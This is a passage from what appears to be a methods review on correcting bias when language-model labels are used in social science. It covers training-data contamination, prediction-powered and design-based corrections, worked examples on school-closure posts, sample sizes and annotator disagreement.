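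| Medium ones | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when contamination is heavy and random. With a single copy, there is little to correct, and the correction adds slightly more error than it removes. The correction fails when the model has seen mainly easy questions, because the model would have answered those correctly anyway. For hard questions, ignoring the model's answers and using q for every item reduces the error to 10.5 points, which is still large. A developer therefore needs some idea of which items leaked before trusting the corrected score.

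Ten inserted items are enough to calibrate the membership scores for a simpler correction that gives less weight to items the model has probably seen. Estimating q well takes several hundred inserted items. Inserted Wikipedia passages often calibrate the membership scores nearly as well as benchmark items do, so a developer may not need to insert items from every new test set.

Only a developer can use this method, because the items have to be inserted during training. Developers could publish the list of inserted items so that outsiders can make corrections, but outsiders would still need token probabilities. The experiments also covered only exact copies, and any improvement on other items counted as real ability, so the method does not correct for task contamination.

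### Benchmarks that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose preventing future contamination by publishing test items in a form that a model can answer but can't train on. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores internal vectors for each token in a cache. To start its answer, it needs only this cache and one more vector from the last token. A benchmark's creators could publish those vectors instead of the text, with the gold labels in plain form. Standard training needs the tokens themselves, so a developer who collected the file couldn't train on the questions in the usual way.

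For this to work, recovering the text from the vectors must be impractical, the model must answer much as it would if given the text, and other models must be able to use a translated version of the vectors. None of these is certain. Researchers have recovered text from the caches of models with an older attention design, though newer designs seem more resistant. Work on connecting parts of different models suggests translation is possible, but Al-Lawati and colleagues have not tested it on a benchmark.

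Storage is manageable. By their figures, 100,000 tokens take up 50 GB for Llama 2 7B, or about 350 MB after compression, so 5,000 school-closure posts of 40 tokens each would need about 700 MB compressed. A more serious drawback for most researchers is that hosted models generally don't let users supply a cache, so the provider would have to cooperate. Readers also couldn't look at the posts to see what the annotators meant by "neutral". And the method can't help with labels that are already public.

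### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a claim about zero-shot classification only if the paper gives the relevant dates and counts. At a minimum, it should report:

1. The model's exact version, its release date and the dates of the runs.
2. The stated training cutoff, and whether it covers training after pretraining. If the developer hasn't disclosed this, the paper should say so.
3. When people wrote the texts, when the labels first became public, and where both are available.
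4. Any earlier queries that sent the texts to the provider, including other teams' queries if known. The paper should state which interface they used, whether they included labels, and whether the terms allowed training on them.
5. Every use of labels, including examples in the prompt and labels used to choose the model, wording, label names, calibration or stopping point. If the prompt came from another paper, its tuning labels belong here too.
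6. The trained classifier's score on the same texts, with the number of labels it used. If there are old and new test sets, the paper should give both systems' scores on both.

The entry for the school-closure posts might read as follows. The developer released the model in September 2026 and gives no cutoff for its later training. Annotators labelled 1,000 posts written in November 2026, and the labels are still private. The team sent the posts to the provider once, without labels, under terms that bar the provider from training on them. It used 208 other gold labels to build the prompt, 8 as examples and 200 to choose among four wordings.

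## Checking and correcting the labels with a small human sample

Researchers usually label text to answer a broader question. For example, a researcher who uses a prompt to label 10,000 posts about closing schools will want to know what share of them support closures, or whether teachers are more supportive than other people. These estimates can be wrong even when most of the labels are correct.

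### How accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

Suppose 30% of teachers' posts and 30% of other people's posts support closures. Teachers write a lot about safety at work, which the model often misclassifies as support. Out of every 100 posts by teachers, it wrongly labels 10 as supportive and misses 2 that are. Out of every 100 other posts, it wrongly labels 3 as supportive and misses 5 that are. Its accuracy seems good, at 88% for teachers and 92% for everyone else, but its labels show 38% support among teachers and 28% among the others, a false difference of 10 points.

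Adding more machine labels makes the researcher more certain of a wrong answer without correcting it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 10 points plus or minus 1.8 with 5,000 posts in each group, and 10 points plus or minus 0.6 with 50,000 in each.

The bias here equals the difference between the groups' average errors: 8 points too high for teachers and 2 too low for the rest. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for a linear regression in which the label is the outcome:

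bias = the coefficients from regressing (machine label − human label) on the explanatory variables.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a result is reliable. Even a model that is equally accurate in every group can distort the differences between groups. If it correctly labels 90% of supportive posts and 90% of the others, a real difference between 40% and 20% support shrinks to one between 42% and 26%. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, yet the regression's 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

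A model's labelling errors can easily correlate with the variable under study. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that cues of prestige shifted a model's annotations by 12 to 13 points, so a researcher comparing famous and unknown writers could mistake this bias for a real difference. Dropping labels the model has little confidence in is not a safe remedy. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that this can itself distort a regression if confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

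### The LLM hacking study

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels change a study's conclusion. They use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks from published social science, including stance. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. About half the groupings were based on information in the original datasets, such as the writer's gender, and the rest on keywords.

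For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on machine labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows how often the regression on machine labels produced a false positive, a false negative, or a significant effect in the wrong direction.

| Source of labels | False positive | Effect missed | Effect reversed | Overall risk |
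|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk, which ranged from 31% to 50% across the models, gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so it does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. The comparison is also strict, because a p-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from machine labels counts as a wrong conclusion. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts that annotators disagreed on, so other projects may face harder material. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though increasing Llama from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered its risk by only 5 percentage points.

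Good labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Conclusions were least reliable when the p-value was close to 0.05. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk, and the style of the prompt explained very little of it. But anyone free to choose among the models and prompts after seeing the results could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

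Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing some machine labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% or more, while analysing 100 human labels alone lowered it to about 10%. Statistical corrections could lower it to about 5%, but they missed real effects far more often than uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. This is partly because a small human sample can't reliably detect small effects. Using the human labels to pick the best model lowered the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Whether people labelled random texts or ones that were difficult for the model made little difference. The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels.

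### Subtracting the average error

The corrections rest on a simple identity. Let f be 1 if the model labels a post supportive and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for a human label. Over the whole collection,

average of y = average of f − average of (f − y).

The researcher knows the first average on the right, because the model has labelled every post. The second is the model's average error, which would require human labels for every post. But it is only an average, so a random sample can estimate it:

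corrected share = average of f over all posts − average of (f − y) over the sample.

Suppose the model labels 34% of the 10,000 posts as supportive. The researcher picks 400 at random and has people label them. In this sample, the model labels 33% as supportive and the people label 28%. The model wrongly labels 9% of the 400 as supportive and misses 4% that the people labelled supportive, so it overstates support by 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from 34% gives a corrected share of 29%.

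Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for many kinds of estimate, building on a method long used in survey sampling. For a share, their 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √( variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N ),

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of machine labels. The difference f − y is 1 for 9% of posts, −1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275. The variance of f is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. The margin is

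1.96 × √( 0.1275/400 + 0.2244/10,000 ) = 0.036,

or 3.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 28%, plus or minus 4.4 points. The uncorrected machine labels would give 34%, plus or minus 0.9, an interval that looks precise but excludes 29%. Almost all of the corrected margin comes from the human sample, so a million machine labels instead of 10,000 would reduce it only from 3.6 to 3.5 points.

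If the model makes many mistakes, the correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. With errors on 25% of posts, evenly split between the two kinds, the margin would be about 5 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the machine labels a weight, λ:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share overall − machine share in the sample).

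A weight of 1 gives the original correction, 28 + (34 − 33) = 29%, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, a weight of about 0.64 gives the most precise estimate, 28.6%, plus or minus 3.2 percentage points.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami, Hinck and colleagues, applies the same correction post by post. It replaces each label with

g + (R/π) × (y − g),

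where g is a prediction of the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that post for the human sample. With 400 posts out of 10,000, π is 0.04, so each error in the sample counts 25 times. If the model's label serves as g, a post that the model wrongly called supportive gets 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. That is absurd as a label, but the average over all 10,000 posts is again 29%.

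Usually g comes from a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the machine label and other features of the post. The researcher fits the model on some of the human-labelled posts and applies it to others, so that no post's own label influences its prediction. The researcher can sample some posts with higher probability than others, for example to get more labels for a rare group, as long as every post's probability is known and above zero.

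The adjusted values can then go into an ordinary regression. In the teacher example, the correction subtracts 8 points from the teachers' share and adds 2 points to everyone else's, which removes the false difference. The correction fixes averages and regression coefficients but not individual labels, so it doesn't help someone who needs to pick out the supportive posts.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, the model's accuracy was 77.6%, but the share of a class estimated from its labels was off by 9 points on average, and the 95% interval almost never contained the true value. With 100 human labels, the corrected interval contained the true value 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a news dataset where the model was right only 40% of the time, the gain over human labels alone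 was much smaller, with the typical error falling from 4.7 points to 4.5.

### What exposure does to the correction

The identity holds for any set of machine labels, however the model produced them. If the model has memorised the gold labels of 3,000 of the 10,000 posts, it will be unusually accurate on those posts, but they will also make up about 30% of a random sample, so the average error in the sample is still an unbiased estimate of the average error in the collection. A researcher who wants to describe these posts doesn't need to know what was in the training data.

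Accuracy figures from a public benchmark don't provide this protection. If the researcher skipped the human sample and relied on a published test on old stance tweets, where the model wrongly labelled 3% as supportive and missed 2%, the correction would be 1 point instead of 5, giving 33%. That estimate could be wrong because the model may have memorised some of the old tweets. It could also be wrong if the model had never seen them, because the new posts have different slang, a different mix of opinions and perhaps a different rule for "neutral".

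The human sample can also fail if the model or the prompt has been adapted to it. If the researcher published those 400 labels last year and a new model was trained on them, the model will label the sample more accurately than the other 9,600 posts. The same can happen if the researcher revised the prompt after reading the errors in the sample. The posts for the correction should be a fresh random draw, with labels that nobody has published or used to write the prompt.

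Claims about how well a model predicts texts beyond the ones tested need a further condition, which Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan call "no training leakage". It requires that

E[ Σ D(r) × ( P(t(r) | D(r) = 1) / P(t(r)) − 1 ) × loss(r) ] = 0.

Here D(r) is 1 if text r is in the researcher's sample, t(r) indicates whether it was in the model's training data, and loss(r) is the penalty for the model's error on it. The fraction compares the probability of that training status among sampled texts with its probability overall. If sampled texts are as likely as any others to have been in the training data, the fraction is 1 and the whole term is zero.

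Suppose half of all posts about school closures were in the training data, and the model misclassifies 5% of those and 20% of the others. Its error rate over all posts is 12.5%. On a public benchmark where 90% of the posts were in the training data, its error rate would be 6.5%. The term in brackets is 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8 for posts in the training data and 0.1/0.5 − 1 = −0.8 for the rest. Averaged over all posts, its product with the error rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = −6 percentage points, which is the amount by which the benchmark understates the error rate.

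Ludwig and colleagues describe several ways to meet the condition, including testing on new or private texts. Researchers can also draw the test texts at random from a known collection, but the result then applies only to that collection and not, for example, to posts written next year, which will all be new to the model. If the researcher labels the entire collection and only wants to describe it, the condition holds automatically.

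Their own example of leakage is predicting from a bill's description whether it will pass a chamber of the US Congress. Given the first half of each description, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word, and telling it to ignore anything after the bill's date reduced this only to 330. They also attribute its accuracy, 91.2% for the House and 92.5% for the Senate, to the bills being in its training data. The accuracy is poor evidence for this, because so few bills pass that always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time.

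### How many posts to label

The interval formula can be turned around to give a sample size. With the error rates in the worked example and 10,000 machine labels, the researcher would need roughly these numbers of human labels:

| Desired margin | With the correction | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 200 | 310 |
| ±3 points | 600 | 860 |
| ±2 points | 1,560 | 1,940 |

A pilot sample of 50 to 100 posts gives rough error rates to put into the formula. Comparing groups takes more labels. If teachers and other people each have 5,000 posts and 400 human labels, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 5 points. A simple random sample may include few teachers, so it is better to sample each group separately, as Fang and colleagues advise for any planned subgroup analysis.

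In tests by Ludwig and colleagues, regressions on 5,000 congressional bills gave nearly unbiased results with either 250 or 125 human labels. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found that the corrections became unstable below 200 labels in regressions with five coefficients. Above that, both corrections were more accurate on average than the human labels alone. The design-based method was usually better, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

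These results seem to conflict with the finding by Baumann and colleagues that human labels alone worked best. But that study counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance, while the others measured the size of the error. Its human samples could also make up as much as 70% of a dataset, which leaves little for machine labels to add.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) report results from three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They ran regressions on three datasets with 300 to 500 human judgments each. The table shows the typical coefficient error for two of the datasets, in percentage points, as a range across the three models.

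| Labels used | Hate speech | Protest events |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |
| Machine labels, full-weight correction | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| Machine labels, design-based correction | 4.8–4.9 | 4.3–4.4 |

The full-weight correction was no better than human labels alone, which shows why a weight or a fitted prediction is useful. For protest events, the uncorrected labels came closest to the truth because the models' bias was smaller than the random error that a few hundred human labels introduce. But a researcher can't know this without human labels. Labelling more texts with the model would not remove the bias, whereas having people label more texts reduces the error of the corrected estimate. An uncorrected interval would also leave out the bias.

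Wang and Li also found that keeping the model's probability for each class, instead of only its top choice, made the design-based correction slightly more accurate for every model and dataset. At small sample sizes, the gain was equivalent to about 6% to 12% of the human labels on two datasets and less on the third. It makes sense to save the probabilities whenever the model provides them.

### When annotators disagree

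The correction makes the estimate match what the annotators would have found if they had labelled everything. If they miss supportive posts that make up 2% of all posts, the corrected share will be about 2 points too low. The correction also can't remove mistakes that the annotators and the model share, such as labelling a well-known campaigner's neutral announcement based on what they remember about the campaigner.

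The researcher therefore has to decide what the right answer is when annotators disagree. One option is to have three people label each post and take the majority. Another is to use the share of annotators who chose "supportive", so that y becomes 0.67 if two out of three did. The correction works the same way with fractions. With the second option, one randomly assigned annotator per post is enough for an unbiased estimate, and the money saved can pay for more posts. Having several people label some of the posts is still useful, because frequent disagreement may mean the codebook is unclear.

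Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from errors caused by the model. Two new annotators label a small sample using the same instructions as the model, and the researcher compares their labels and the model's with the gold labels. If people are wrong at a rate h and the model at a rate m, the method attributes m × h/(h + m) of the model's error rate to the task. With h at 10% and m at 15%, it attributes 6 percentage points to the task and 9 to the model. This split is only a rule of thumb, because if people and the model were wrong equally often, it would still attribute half the model's errors to the model, although the task might explain all of them.

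Their method also distinguishes errors between neighbouring categories from larger ones. In the school-closure task, labelling a supporter as neutral would be a neighbouring error, while labelling a supporter as an opponent would be a larger one. If people also make many neighbouring errors, rewriting the prompt is unlikely to help much, and the codebook probably needs revising first.

Some concepts are too vague for a researcher to describe a human labelling procedure they would trust. Ludwig and colleagues accept that defining such a concept as whatever the model labels as that concept makes the estimate valid by definition, but they point out that another model or prompt may reverse the finding. When they had five OpenAI models label financial headlines with nine prompts each, the estimated relation between good news and share prices varied in size and even in direction.

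### The cost of the human sample

The researcher still needs 400 human labels, even though prompting was meant to avoid labelling. If each label costs 50 cents, the sample costs $200, compared with $5,000 for the whole collection. Any serious check of the model's accuracy would require a similar sample anyway, and the researcher can use the same labels for both the check and the correction.

The objection is stronger when the researcher wants only one overall figure. The 400 human labels alone estimate it to within 4.4 points, and narrowing that to 3.6 without the model would take about 190 more human labels, or $95. The machine labels save little more than that, but they would cost only 50 cents at the price Šuppa and Kopčan paid for Jev. If there are only a few hundred posts in total, labelling them all by hand is simpler, and Fang and colleagues note that it can also be cheaper once the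 time spent on prompts is counted. The model is more valuable when the researcher also needs a label for every post.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a correction that needs no human labels. It takes labels from at least three models and estimates each model's error rates from how the models agree and disagree. This works only if the models' errors are independent among texts with the same true label and the same measured features, such as difficulty. To help meet this condition, Egami and Shin suggest using different families of models and varying the prompts at random. With more than three models, the researcher can partly test whether the condition holds.

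Ludwig and colleagues are sceptical of such assumptions because models share so much training data. Comparing models' labels also can't reveal an annotation convention that all the models miss, such as the rule for shared headlines, but a few dozen human labels could.
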